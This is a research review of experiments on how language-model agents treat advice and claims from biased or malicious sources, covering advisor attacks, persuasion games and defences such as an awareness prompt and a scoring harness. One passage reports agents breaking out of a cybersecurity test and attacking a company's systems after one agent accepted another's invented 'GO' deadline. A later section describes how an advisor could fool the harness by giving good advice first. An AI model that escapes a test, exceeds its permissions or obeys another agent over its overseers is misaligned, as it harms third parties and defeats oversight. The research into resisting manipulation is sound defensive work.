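The table shows how often the agents succeeded, averaged over the six models.

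| Task | No advice | Malicious advice | Benevolent advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation (4 tasks) | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Online commerce (10 tasks) | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Code merging (10 tasks) | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Average of the three | 71% | 31% | 91% |

Malicious advice lowered success by 40.6 points on average, and good advice raised it by 19.9. The task sets are small, so results for individual models are unreliable. For example, Claude Opus 4.8's 75-point drop in web navigation amounts to three tasks out of four. The overall direction is much more reliable, because malicious advice lowered success in all eighteen combinations of model and task type.

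It is less clear that the agents trusted the advisor too much. Their trust would be justified if every advisor were benevolent, and the prompt gives them no reason to expect otherwise. With these averages, agents do better with advice than alone as long as fewer than about one in three advisors are malicious. In the experiment the advisor was malicious in half the conditions, and at that rate the agents would succeed 61 per cent of the time with advice and 71 per cent without it. The realistic rate depends on where the agent works. An agent reading messages on an open marketplace may meet many more malicious advisors than one working in a team of agents from a single company.

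The defence is weaker than it seems, because the agents could have checked the advice against their options. *Under the Influence* also asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to +1 (the best possible step). On average, they rated malicious advice −0.47 and benevolent advice +0.54. All six models distinguished the two, although Claude Opus 4.8 rated malicious advice only slightly negative, at −0.17. In web navigation, even benevolent advice averaged +0.05, perhaps because every site in that task looks dangerous.

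An agent that acted on these ratings would have rejected most of the malicious advice without knowing anything about the advisor. In this experiment, unlike the ones about motives, the agents only needed to use an assessment they could make when asked, not infer a hidden goal.

A further test used Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where mistakes have no serious consequences. Malicious advice lowered success by 20 points on average, but Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.8-27B did not get worse. Models are therefore susceptible to malicious advice outside scams and viruses too, though they may be less so.

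### Why models act on advice they can see is bad

Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results on YouTube transcripts to distraction, and the evidence partly supports this. Their reminder about motives raised all twelve correlations, which suggests that the models had been overlooking something relevant, but none rose above 0.31. Distraction is a poor explanation for the other experiments, because the workplace threads are shorter than 500 tokens and the agents received one or two sentences of advice just when they had to decide. Bad advice also did the least damage in code-merging tasks, where the agent has to read the most technical material.

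*Under the Influence* suggests that models may have learned naive trust from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people prefer. A model rewarded for satisfying users might learn to go along with whatever it reads. The paper does not test this explanation.

Pradhan and Goley have some evidence against it, at least for impossible statistics. They could see when the blind spot appeared because the developers of OLMo 3 released versions of the model from successive stages of training. It was already there after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. At that point, the model gave the analyst only 0.02 more weight for valid statistics than for impossible ones, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The gap was still 0.02 after the next stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on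 pairs of better and worse answers and serves a similar purpose to human feedback. Over that stage, the effect of a well-described method fell from 0.61 to 0.50.

This evidence covers only one family of models and a failure to check numbers, which may have different causes from trust in a persuasive stranger. Preference training can create misplaced trust in another way. Song and colleagues found that when one site more often supplied the better item in the training pairs, agents learned to prefer the site itself. Balancing the pairs reduced an existing preference.

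Both findings fit the simpler explanation that models learn cues usually associated with quality. In published text, competent descriptions of method usually come with correct statistics, so a model can do well by trusting the description without checking the numbers. Pradhan and Goley propose this explanation for their own results, though they did not test it directly. Friendly advice may work the same way. Most suggestions in a model's training data come from people trying to help, so a model that follows them will usually be right. A biased advisor can exploit this habit because the cues are easy to imitate.

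The experiments point to different reasons why models fail to use judgements they are able to make. In most of the workplace threads, the models seem not to have made the judgement at all. Pradhan and Goley trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of Qwen and OLMo to tell valid statistics from impossible ones. When the claim appeared alone, a probe trained on one scenario could usually separate the two in another, with an average score of about 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. This score somewhat overstates the probes' performance because it counts a consistently reversed answer as a success. In the four-source threads, the score was 0.52 for Qwen and 0.56 for OLMo. So the models could check the numbers, but there was little sign that they did so while combining sources. Switching on reasoning did not fix this in any of the four models where the researchers could control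 it.

In a minority of traces, the model instead states the problem with a source but relies on it anyway. In one, an analyst claimed 49 per cent retention when the other sources averaged about 82 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 called his interval unrealistically precise but still gave his analysis significant weight, and estimated 52 to 55 per cent.

It is not yet clear which pattern applies to the advised agents. *Under the Influence* concludes that they can evaluate the advice but trust the advisor instead. That may be right, but it depends on whether the models saw the advisor's argument when they rated the action. The rating question that the paper prints, which is part of its proposed remedy, leaves the argument out. If the models gave their −0.47 without reading it, they may have followed the bad advice because the argument persuaded them, not because they ignored their own better judgement.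 They might have rated the action highly after reading the argument.

An experimenter could settle this by asking for the rating in the same conversation, after the advisor's message and before the choice. If the rating stays low and the agent still complies, the agent is failing to act on its own judgement. If the rating rises, the agent needs protection from the argument itself. The answer format may also contribute, because the agents had to reply with only a letter or number and could not weigh the advice in writing.

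One case from outside these experiments looks more like an agent setting aside its own judgement. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Under the Influence*, one agent had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared message board, along with an invented six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and ran the code, although the other agent had no authority to approve this.

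## In games with payoffs, are model receivers too trusting or too suspicious?

Most experiments on stated motives ask a model for a rating, and the model loses nothing if the rating is wrong. In games with payoffs, the receiver's score depends on its beliefs, so an experimenter can measure how much it loses by trusting or doubting. In the largest such tournament, model receivers disbelieved many true claims, but the gap between good and bad receivers came almost entirely from how much they spent on checking claims. Nobody seems to have run the simplest such game, in which a model receives one report from an advisor with a stated numerical bias.

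### A tournament with checkable claims

Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, had language models play a game called MixTalk. In one version, a seller knows 12 or 24 facts about a used car, each scored from 0 to 4. The buyer can pay to check facts such as the service record, but half of the facts, such as how gently the last owner drove, can't be checked. The seller chooses which facts to make claims about, pays a fee for each claim and adds a short sales pitch. After reading the message, the buyer buys a limited number of checks (two to four in the 12-fact games, three to eight in the 24-fact games) and then estimates the score of every fact. Other versions apply the same rules to a job application or an insurance claim.

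The buyer knows exactly what the seller wants. For some facts, the seller scores when the buyer's estimate is correct, so their interests match. For the rest, the seller scores more the higher the estimate is. The buyer also knows which facts tend to go together, for example that cars with complete service records are usually more reliable. The buyer's payoff is its accuracy, from 0 to 1, minus a deduction for its checks. If a fully reliable check contradicts any claim, the seller loses its whole reward for persuasion and the buyer gets an accuracy score of 1.

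Five models played both roles, and each of the 25 pairings played 90 games at each size. Mahmud and colleagues used four measures of how a receiver responds to the sender's claims. For example, a seller might claim a score of 4 each for service record, mechanical condition and reliability when the true scores are 4, 4 and 2, and the buyer might estimate 4, 3 and 2.

- Skepticism is the share of claims that the buyer doesn't accept exactly, here two of the three.
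- Paranoia is the share of claims that the buyer rejects although they are true. Here it is one of the three, the mechanical condition.
- Pessimism concerns the facts that the seller left out. It is how far the buyer's estimates fall below the average it should have expected before hearing anything.
- Judgment is the accuracy of all the buyer's estimates, including those for facts the seller left out.

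Each measure gives more weight to facts that matter more to the buyer. The table shows the results for the 12-fact games.

| Receiver | Skepticism | Paranoia | Pessimism | Judgment | Cost of checks | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
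| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

The payoff equals judgment minus the cost of checks, apart from rounding, and judgment hardly varies between models, so the ranking mostly reflects how little each model spent on checks. GPT-4.1-mini, the only one of the five that doesn't reason at length before answering, spent more on checks than perfect accuracy could have earned it, so it would have done better by checking nothing. In the 24-fact games, judgment also varied little, from 0.75 to 0.77, while the cost of checks ranged from 0.20 for GPT-5-mini and Gemini to 0.74 for GPT-4.1-mini.

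### Whether the doubting was excessive

GPT-5-mini disbelieved true claims twice as often as Gemini. It correctly rejected 34% of claims and Gemini correctly rejected 31%, calculated by subtracting paranoia from skepticism. Overall, GPT-5-mini rejected 14 percentage points more of the claims than Gemini did, and true claims made up 11 of those points.

The figures also give a minimum for how often the models rejected true claims. Grok, Kimi and GPT-4.1-mini each rightly rejected 0.37 of the claims, so at least that share were false and at most 0.63 were true. GPT-5-mini therefore rejected at least a third of the true claims, and Gemini at least a sixth. This assumes that all the receivers heard a similar mix of true and false claims, which is reasonable because they played the same games against the same five senders.

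Paranoia of a third doesn't necessarily mean that a buyer overcorrects. If many sellers inflate a fact and the buyer can't tell which ones, its best estimate will be somewhat below the claim, so every honest claim about that fact will add to its paranoia. Lowering a true 4 to a 3 also adds as much to paranoia as lowering it to a 0. GPT-5-mini's suspicion seems to have done it very little harm, since its judgment was only 0.01 below Gemini's and its payoff was the highest of the five.

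Judgment is an imperfect guide to how well a model interprets claims. The published figures appear to include the full marks that a receiver gets for catching a lie, since judgment minus costs closely matches the payoffs. A receiver could therefore score well by exposing one false claim and misreading the rest. Checking probably also explains GPT-4.1-mini's low paranoia, because it paid for far more checking than the others, and a receiver that has checked a true claim has no reason to doubt it.

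A more useful test would separate facts on which the seller's and buyer's interests match from facts the seller wants to inflate. A receiver that accounts for the seller's motives should believe most claims about the first kind and discount claims about the second. A receiver that doubted both kinds equally would be suspicious without being vigilant, but it could have the same skepticism score. Mahmud and colleagues gave the receivers enough information to make this distinction, but their measures combine the two kinds of fact.

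### What the receivers made of silence

A seller can also mislead by leaving things out. In the 24-fact games, senders left out facts that made up at least half of the total importance. As receivers in those games, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini had pessimism scores between −0.02 and 0.00, so they treated a missing fact as if it were average.

Silence isn't necessarily bad news here, because making a claim costs money and a seller may leave out a good fact that isn't worth the fee. The receivers' neutral response to silence is wrong only if the omitted facts were worse than average, which the tournament didn't measure. Mahmud and colleagues do give an example of an error, in which a claimant leaves out the patient's risk factors. The insurer's model detects the omission but links it to severe symptoms and assesses the claim too favourably.

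### Good senders and good receivers

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill as a sender and skill as a receiver are "largely inverse". Kimi was among the best senders and the second-worst receiver, while Gemini was among the best receivers and earned the least as a sender. But GPT-5-mini did well in both roles, and GPT-4.1-mini did badly in both. Across all five models, the correlation between average payoffs in the two roles is about +0.3. Without GPT-4.1-mini it is about −0.6, but four models are too few to establish a trade-off.

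The senders differed in honesty, which matters more for the receivers. GPT-4.1-mini never made a false claim at either size, although its prompt told it to persuade. Grok and Kimi often lied about facts the buyer could check and exaggerated those it couldn't. A receiver that knew it was dealing with GPT-4.1-mini should have believed every claim. But the receivers had no record of any sender and had to treat them all alike, which limited how well any receiver could do.

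The tournament's measure of regret doesn't account for this limit. For each game, Mahmud and colleagues subtract a receiver's payoff from the best payoff that any of the five receivers got against the same sender, then average the differences. Against its worst sender, GPT-5-mini had a regret of 0.19 and Gemini 0.20. But the best of five payoffs partly reflects luck, and no receiver could have known in advance whose approach would work, so the true room for improvement is probably smaller.

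The setting also made a difference, even though the job, insurance and car versions have identical payoffs. In the 12-fact games, Kimi earned 0.48 as receiver in the job version and 0.28 in the car version. The figures don't show whether it was more suspicious of car sellers or just spent more on checks. But in the 24-fact games, Kimi did best in the car version.

### Taking the checks away

Mahmud and colleagues reran the tournament's game for one pair, with Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver, under two other sets of rules. In the cheap-talk version, claims were free and the receiver couldn't check anything. In the disclosure version, the receiver learned the truth about any fact the sender chose to mention.

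With cheap talk, Grok fabricated and exaggerated much more, and GPT-5-mini's judgment was worst, with both paranoia and pessimism rising. With disclosure, Grok almost stopped lying and instead left out unfavourable facts, and GPT-5-mini's judgment was best.

GPT-5-mini adjusted in the right direction, but it is unclear whether it adjusted by the right amount. It had no feedback from earlier games, so it must have expected more lies because the rules made lying free. Its accuracy would have fallen anyway, because it lost the checks and the full marks for catching a lie while facing a less honest sender. Paranoia is also hard to compare across the versions, because free claims may have led Grok to make more of them, and more lying left fewer true claims to doubt. The experiment also used the most suspicious receiver in the tournament, so the rise in unfounded doubt may be smaller for other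 models.

### A supplier who hears a forecast

Özer and colleagues (2011) studied people in a game closer to pure cheap talk, with money at stake. A manufacturer has a private forecast of demand and reports it to a supplier, who then decides how much capacity to build. The manufacturer benefits from extra capacity and doesn't bear the cost if demand falls short, so it has a reason to exaggerate. Manufacturers reported higher demand when their forecasts were higher, and suppliers built more when they received higher reports, although standard theory predicts that the reports will be uninformative and that suppliers will ignore them.

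*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeats this study with language models playing 40 manufacturers and 40 suppliers over 30 rounds. The table shows how much the manufacturer's message rose for each extra unit in its forecast, and how much the supplier's capacity rose for each extra unit in the message. Multiplying the two gives the share of a change in the forecast that reached the supplier's decision.

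| Model | Message per unit of forecast | Capacity per unit of message | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B | 0.87 | 0.63 | 55% |
| Llama-70B | 0.96 | 0.40 | 38% |
| Qwen-32B | 0.99 | 0.35 | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 0.28 | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 9% |

All six suppliers were too trusting by the equilibrium standard, because they should have ignored the message. But at least the Llama and Qwen suppliers were probably too suspicious by the best-response standard, as Chung and Harbaugh's human clients were. Their manufacturers' messages rose almost one for one with the forecast, so a supplier could have subtracted any constant exaggeration and relied on the result.

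However, a weight of 0.4 doesn't necessarily mean distrust. The messages may have varied for reasons unrelated to the forecast, which would justify a smaller weight. A model may also prefer to stay near a middling capacity whatever it hears. An experimenter could measure this tendency by adding a version in which the manufacturer has no reason to exaggerate. The models are also old, so the results are a weak guide to current ones.

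### Persuasion games with different receivers

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, tested different receiving models against the same sender. The sender tried to raise the receiver's support for a contested claim on a seven-point scale, with either one message or three rounds of conversation. The 475 claims came from collections of human debates. DeepSeek-R1 was the sender in the main comparison, and a second comparison tested the same receivers against a much weaker sender, the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The table shows the average shift towards the sender's side, in points.

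| Receiver | Llama 3.2 3B, one message | DeepSeek-R1, one message | DeepSeek-R1, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.21 | 1.48 | 1.81 |

Cheng and You call Mistral the most persuadable receiver and Llama the least, which holds for a single message. After three rounds, however, Qwen had moved less than Llama. A receiver that resists persuasion in a short test may still be persuaded by further messages.

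Mistral moved 1.21 points for the weak sender, about four-fifths of what it moved for the strong one, DeepSeek-R1, so much of its movement had little to do with who was arguing. Llama did not move for the weak sender and moved slightly for the strong one. The difference between senders was nearly the same for both receivers, 0.27 points for Mistral and 0.24 for Llama. The two were therefore about equally sensitive to the strength of the argument, but Mistral was much readier to agree. In signal-detection terms, this looks like a difference in threshold, though a more persuasive message is not necessarily truer.

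These games provide little evidence about how models treat known bias. In Cheng and You's formal description, the receiver's response depends on the message, its prior belief and its own payoffs, but not on what the sender stands to gain. The claims are also matters of opinion, so no shift can be shown to be too large. Forty-five people who read transcripts of the Llama receiver found its changes of mind reasonable in direction and size, but nobody rated Mistral's.

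Bayesian theory gives some reason to think that the larger shifts were excessive. If a receiver knows how a sender chooses its messages, those messages should not change its belief on average, because the effects of favourable and unfavourable ones cancel out. The average action can still move in the sender's favour, as when Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge convicts 60 defendants while believing that only 30 are guilty. But a seven-point scale follows belief more closely than a verdict does. A receiver that expected one-sided advocacy should therefore have moved little on average, unless the arguments contained real information that made these claims more plausible than it had thought. It is hard to attribute Mistral's shift of nearly a point and a half to such information.

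### What changes when the sender is bound by a rule

Cheng and You build on Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory, in which the sender commits to a published rule for making recommendations, but the sender in Cheng and You's experiments just writes an argument. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that commitment lets a receiver that knows the rule check, before hearing anything, whether following each recommendation would be in its interest. For each possible state, the receiver multiplies the probability of the state by the probability that the rule produces the recommendation in that state, and then by the gain from following the recommendation instead of taking a given alternative action. It adds the results across states, and if the total is negative for any alternative, it should not follow the recommendation.

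The vacuum cleaner shop has a rule for every ten customers: it recommends the expensive machine to the five it suits and to three of the five it doesn't. Suppose that getting the right machine is worth 1 more than getting the wrong one. Following the recommendation then gains 5 and loses 3 over the ten customers, so a shopping agent should follow it if the rule is binding. If the shop recommended the machine to everyone, the gains and losses would be equal and the recommendation would be worthless. If the rule isn't binding, the agent has to do this calculation with its own estimate of how the shop behaves.

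A receiver can also refuse to cooperate until the sender offers a better rule. Lin and colleagues point out that a receiver can always ignore the sender and act on its prior belief, which gives it some bargaining power in a long relationship. They gave five models 87 bargaining and persuasion problems to solve and told them to be rational and self-interested. On the problems with known solutions, the correlation between the models' answers and the theory was 0.89 for o3, 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1, and between 0.28 and 0.49 for the three chat models.

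In long persuasion games where o3 played both roles and the same side always proposed the rule, the two sides agreed on terms in all 12 runs, and the proposer got 0.66 out of a possible 0.67. When the two sides took turns proposing, the one whose terms were accepted got 0.49 on average. So the receiver held out for better terms only when it would get a turn to propose. This is sound play according to the theory. It shows that a reasoning model can work out whether a rule is worth accepting, but not that it would do so unprompted when a shop published its rule.

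### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have made a language model the receiver in Crawford and Sobel's game with a stated numerical bias. None appears to have done so in a Gneezy-style deception game either, where an informed player tells another which of two options pays better. Similar-sounding research usually measures something else. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) adds a message to simple two-player games, but it measures how often the sender misstates what it will do, not how much the other player believes it.

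Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, let four small models exchange a one-sentence message before each round of repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models switched actions between rounds 19 per cent of the time with messages and 64 per cent without, so non-binding messages clearly affect them. But neither player in these games has information the other lacks, so there is no report to discount, and each model both writes and reads messages.

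An experimenter could test this directly by explaining the rules of Crawford and Sobel's game to the model, stating the advisor's bias, b, and asking for an answer to a report such as "the number is 0.70". Because the model can't tell from a single game whether the advisor is honest, the experimenter only has to vary the reported number and b, and can work out afterwards how the model's answers would have scored against any kind of advisor.

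The table shows how five receivers would answer the same two reports at b = 0.04 and b = 0.12. The loss columns give the average squared error when the advisor always adds b, as most of Hasani Balyani and colleagues' model advisors did. Reports and answers can fall outside the scale.

| Receiver | b = 0.04: hears 0.30 | hears 0.70 | loss | b = 0.12: hears 0.30 | hears 0.70 | loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
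| Credulous: believes the report | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.0016 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.0144 |
| Subtracts b | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Equilibrium: acts on the interval's midpoint | 0.345 | 0.755 | 0.0165 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.0568 |
| Overcorrecting: subtracts 2b | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.0016 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.0144 |
| Ignores the report | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.083 |

The equilibrium receiver in the table uses the reported number to infer which interval contains the true value. At b = 0.04 the intervals meet at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51, so it answers a report of 0.70 with a higher number, 0.755. At b = 0.12 the only boundary is 0.26, so it gives the same answer to both reports. It does badly here because an advisor that adds b pushes some reports over a boundary. The theory doesn't fix what the words mean, so the evidence for equilibrium play would be a stepped pattern of answers rather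 than any particular set of values.

The other types of receiver can also be recognised by plotting their answers against the reports. Receivers that believe the report, subtract b or subtract 2b all produce a straight line with a slope of 1, at different heights. A receiver that distrusts messages in general, or just prefers safe answers, produces a flatter line, with answers pulled towards 0.50. Repeating the test with b = 0 would show how much of that pull is unrelated to bias. The answers need at least two decimal places, because a model that rounded to one would answer 0.7 at b = 0.04 whether or not it subtracted the bias.

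Reversing the bias would show whether the model understands the advisor's motive or only reacts to it. An advisor that wants the answer to be 0.12 too low will probably understate, so a receiver that hears 0.70 should answer 0.82. A receiver that has learned to mark down any biased advice would answer 0.58. Experiments with an upward bias can't distinguish these two receivers because both would mark the advice down.

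As receivers, current reasoning models would probably subtract the advisor's bias, b, from its report, though this is an inference from how they behave as advisors. In a comprehension check, Hasani Balyani and colleagues asked models which action the advisor and the receiver would each prefer. The reasoning models got both right in 41 of 45 attempts, and the others in 39 of 60. When a prompt gave the number of equilibrium intervals, the reasoning models could often state an interval correctly, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages. None of them played the equilibrium without that hint. As receivers, they therefore seem unlikely to give a single answer for each interval, as the equilibrium predicts. The weaker models may well take the report at face value.

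Subtracting the stated bias b is correct only if the advisor adds b to the true value, so a second stage should give the model a record of the advisor's past reports and the true values. If the advisor has always told the truth, the receiver should stop subtracting, even though the stated bias hasn't changed. If the advisor has always added 0.36, the receiver should subtract 0.36.

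## Can a model be made to discount the right reports and not all of them?

Most remedies researchers have tried make language models doubt good and bad advice alike. A few also help models tell the two apart, mostly when the remedy names the flaw to look for or when the model can judge the advised action for itself. Only tests that include good advice can distinguish this improvement from general doubt.

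### Reminding the model about motives

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. In a test on YouTube advertisements, Wu and colleagues asked the models to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". Across the twelve combinations of model, role and answering style, the average correlation with the Bayesian model of motivated advice rose from 0.06 to 0.18. For GPT-4o answering directly as the decision-maker, it rose from 0.121 to 0.234. Prompts about bias in general, or about the norms of cooperative conversation, helped less.

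Wu and colleagues count eight of the twelve gains as statistically significant. That count may be too high, because if the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples, a gain of 0.11 with 300 transcripts could easily be due to chance. But all twelve correlations rose, which would rarely happen by chance.

Equal suspicion of every report cannot explain the gain, because it would leave the correlations unchanged. The reminder made the models' opinions of the products depend more on their opinions of the channels. Nobody knows whether this made the product ratings more accurate, because the experiment has no independent measure of how good the products were.

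### Telling the model what to check

Pradhan and Goley tested three prompts on their workplace threads, in which an analyst disagrees with three other sources and supports his figure with valid or impossible statistics. The general prompt told the model to think carefully and evaluate all sources critically. The statistical prompt told it to verify that each source's numbers were consistent and flag any that were not. The checklist prompt listed specific checks, such as the width of confidence intervals and the highest plausible correlation.

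The general prompt barely reduced trust in impossible statistics. The statistical prompt lowered the weight on them in all six models, by between 0.04 and 0.24, but it also lowered the weight on valid statistics, by between 0.03 and 0.17. Only Claude Opus 4.5 lowered the weight on impossible statistics much more than on valid ones. The table shows the weight each model gave the analyst with no extra prompt and with the checklist.

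| Model | No extra prompt: impossible | valid | gap | Checklist: impossible | valid | gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
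| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.11 |

The checklist made the models somewhat better at telling good reports from bad. The gap between the weight they gave the analyst when his statistics were valid and when they were impossible widened in all six models, from 0.04 on average to 0.18. Pradhan and Goley conclude that even the checklist produces blanket scepticism, and no prompt lowered trust in impossible statistics alone, although GPT-5.4 came close with the checklist. But Haiku, Qwen and OLMo did not become more sceptical overall. All three gave the analyst more weight when his statistics were valid, and Qwen and OLMo also did so when the statistics were impossible.

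The checklist also made the most capable models give less weight to sound reports. Suppose the other sources average 46 per cent and the analyst reports 75. With these weights, the checklist would move Opus 4.5's estimate from about 65 to 54 when the analyst's statistics are impossible, and from about 66 to 60.5 when they are sound. The checklist is also unrealistic, as Pradhan and Goley say, because whoever writes it must already know what the false statistics look like, and an agent reading a seller's message has no such list.

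### Warning an agent that its advisor may be malicious

*Under the Influence* tests two remedies on agents that receive advice from a stranger with a hidden goal. One is an awareness prompt, which tells the agent that the recommendation "can either be helpful or manipulative" and that it should follow the recommendation only if it believes it is correct.

Averaged over web navigation, online commerce and code merging, this prompt raised the agents' success rate by 18.1 percentage points when the advice was malicious and lowered it by 15.6 points when the advice was benevolent. If half the advisors were malicious, agents would gain little more than one point, which suggests that the prompt mainly made them less willing to follow anyone. The prompt raised success under malicious advice by less than one point in code merging, where that advice consists of plausible technical objections.

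### A harness that scores the advice

The other remedy is a vigilance harness, a program that controls what the agent sees and makes the final choice by formula. It is meant to keep a persuasive argument away from the part of the system that judges the action. At each decision, the harness sends the model three queries in separate contexts:

1. The model reads the advice and states which action the advisor recommends.
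2. Without seeing the advice, the model estimates the value v of that action, from −1 to +1.
3. Without seeing the advice or the estimate, the model chooses an action of its own.

The harness also keeps a running estimate λ, between 0 and 1, of how far to trust the advisor. It treats (1 + v)/2 as the probability that a benevolent advisor would recommend such an action, and (1 − v)/2 as the probability that a malicious one would. Bayes' rule then gives the updated probability P that the advisor is benevolent:

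P = λ(1 + v) / [λ(1 + v) + (1 − λ)(1 − v)]

The harness moves λ only part of the way towards P:

new λ = λ + α × |v| × (P − λ)

The constant α is 0.5 in the experiments. The researchers set τ, the agent's own competence, to an estimate of how often the agent succeeds at that task without advice. If the advisor and the agent favour different actions, the harness takes the advised action only if λ is greater than τ.

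Suppose λ starts at 0.5 and τ is 0.7. If the model gives the advised action a value of −0.6, P is 0.2 and λ falls by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3, to 0.41, so the harness rejects the advice. If the model gives the action a value of +0.6, P is 0.8 and λ rises to 0.59. The harness still rejects the advice because λ is below 0.7, even though the model gave the action a positive value.

The partial update causes the second rejection. Bayes' rule alone would have put the probability that the advisor is benevolent at 0.8, which is high enough for the agent to follow the advice. With the partial update, the agent follows a first recommendation that conflicts with its own choice only if the model values that recommendation above about 0.89. An advisor whose recommendations the model always values at +0.6 would first override the agent's choice on its third recommendation, when λ reaches 0.73.

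The average results fit this picture of a harness that seldom listens.

| Remedy | Success with malicious advice | Success with benevolent advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Awareness prompt | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |
| Agent without any advice | 71% | 71% |

The harness raised success under malicious advice by 36.4 points, twice as much as the awareness prompt did, but lowered it under benevolent advice by 17.2 points. With the harness, agents' success rates under both kinds of advice are within 5 points of their rate with no advisor. Most of the protection therefore comes from ignoring the advisor.

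### A less cautious setting

*Under the Influence* recommends setting τ close to the agent's true ability, but its tests with other values suggest that a lower setting would have made better use of the model's judgement. In code merging and online commerce, the agent makes one decision per task, so λ can only end up between 0.25 and 0.75. A τ of 0.2 therefore makes the agent follow all advice, and a τ of 0.8 makes it reject any that conflicts with its own choice. With a τ of 0.5, it follows conflicting advice exactly when the model gives the action a positive value. The table averages the success rates for these two tasks.

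| Setting | Malicious advice | Benevolent advice |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 31% | 95% |
| Awareness prompt | 46% | 82% |
| Harness, τ = 0.2 | 0% | 100% |
| Harness, τ = 0.5 | 57% | 97% |
| Harness, τ = estimated own success rate | 65% | 78% |
| Harness, τ = 0.8 | 67% | 69% |

At τ = 0.5, agents kept all the benefit of good advice, and bad advice lowered their success rate by only about 10 points from the 67 per cent they achieved alone. They distinguished good advice from bad using the model's own estimate of the advised action.

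The finding is tentative because there were only ten tasks of each kind, and choosing the best setting after seeing the results tends to overstate how well it works. The same setting failed badly in web navigation, where agents succeeded 46 per cent of the time with malicious advice, 33 per cent with benevolent advice and 79 per cent alone. Models there valued even the right links at close to zero, so those values provided little information for λ to use. In the Sokoban puzzles, where models were worse at recognising bad moves, the awareness prompt beat the harness under malicious advice.

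A more basic limitation is that the harness can only identify bad advice that the model could have identified without the advisor's help. Suppose the shopping agent cannot tell whether the $150 or the $400 vacuum cleaner would suit the woman's flat. It would value both at about 0, λ would stay at 0.5, and with any τ above 0.5 the agent would follow its own guess. The shop's model has sales and returns records that could settle the question, so the harness would discard the advice when it is most useful. A disclosed commission could enter the harness as a lower starting value of λ, but the experiments did not include advisors with stated motives.

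An advisor could also exploit the running estimate by giving good advice before bad advice. With a τ of 0.7, five recommendations that the model values at +0.6 bring λ to 0.83. If the advisor then recommends an action that the model values at −0.6, λ falls only to 0.75, and the harness takes the bad action. The advisors in the experiments were either benevolent or malicious throughout a task, so none tried this.

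### How many malicious advisors make a remedy worthwhile

Whether a remedy helps overall depends on how often advisors are malicious. If p is the share of malicious advisors and all failures are equally bad, the harness is better than no remedy when 36.4p is greater than 17.2(1 − p), or when p is above about 32 per cent. The awareness prompt is better than no remedy when p is above about 46 per cent.

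An agent can also ignore all advice. Averaged over the three tasks, this works best when more than about 39 per cent of advisors are malicious, while an agent with no remedy does best when fewer than about 32 per cent are. The harness does best only between these two figures, by less than two points, and the awareness prompt is never the best option.

Failures under malicious and benevolent advice rarely do equal harm. A buyer who falls for a scam may lose everything she paid, while one who turns down good advice may only get a slightly worse deal. If failures under malicious advice do ten times as much harm, the harness does better than no remedy once about 4.5 per cent of advisors are malicious, and the awareness prompt does once about 8 per cent are. But unequal harm also favours ignoring the advisor, so it doesn't make either remedy better than doing that.

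With the harness, unlike the prompt or plain refusal, a user can read the value estimates and see why the agent rejected a recommendation. But the harness uses more tokens per decision than the prompt does, and it needs a reasonable estimate of the agent's unaided success rate, which a user may not have for a new kind of task.

### Instructions for resisting a user

Basta and colleagues simulated users who pressed a model for a different answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way four times. Whether right or wrong, the users gave no argument and only disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated themselves or cited a textbook.

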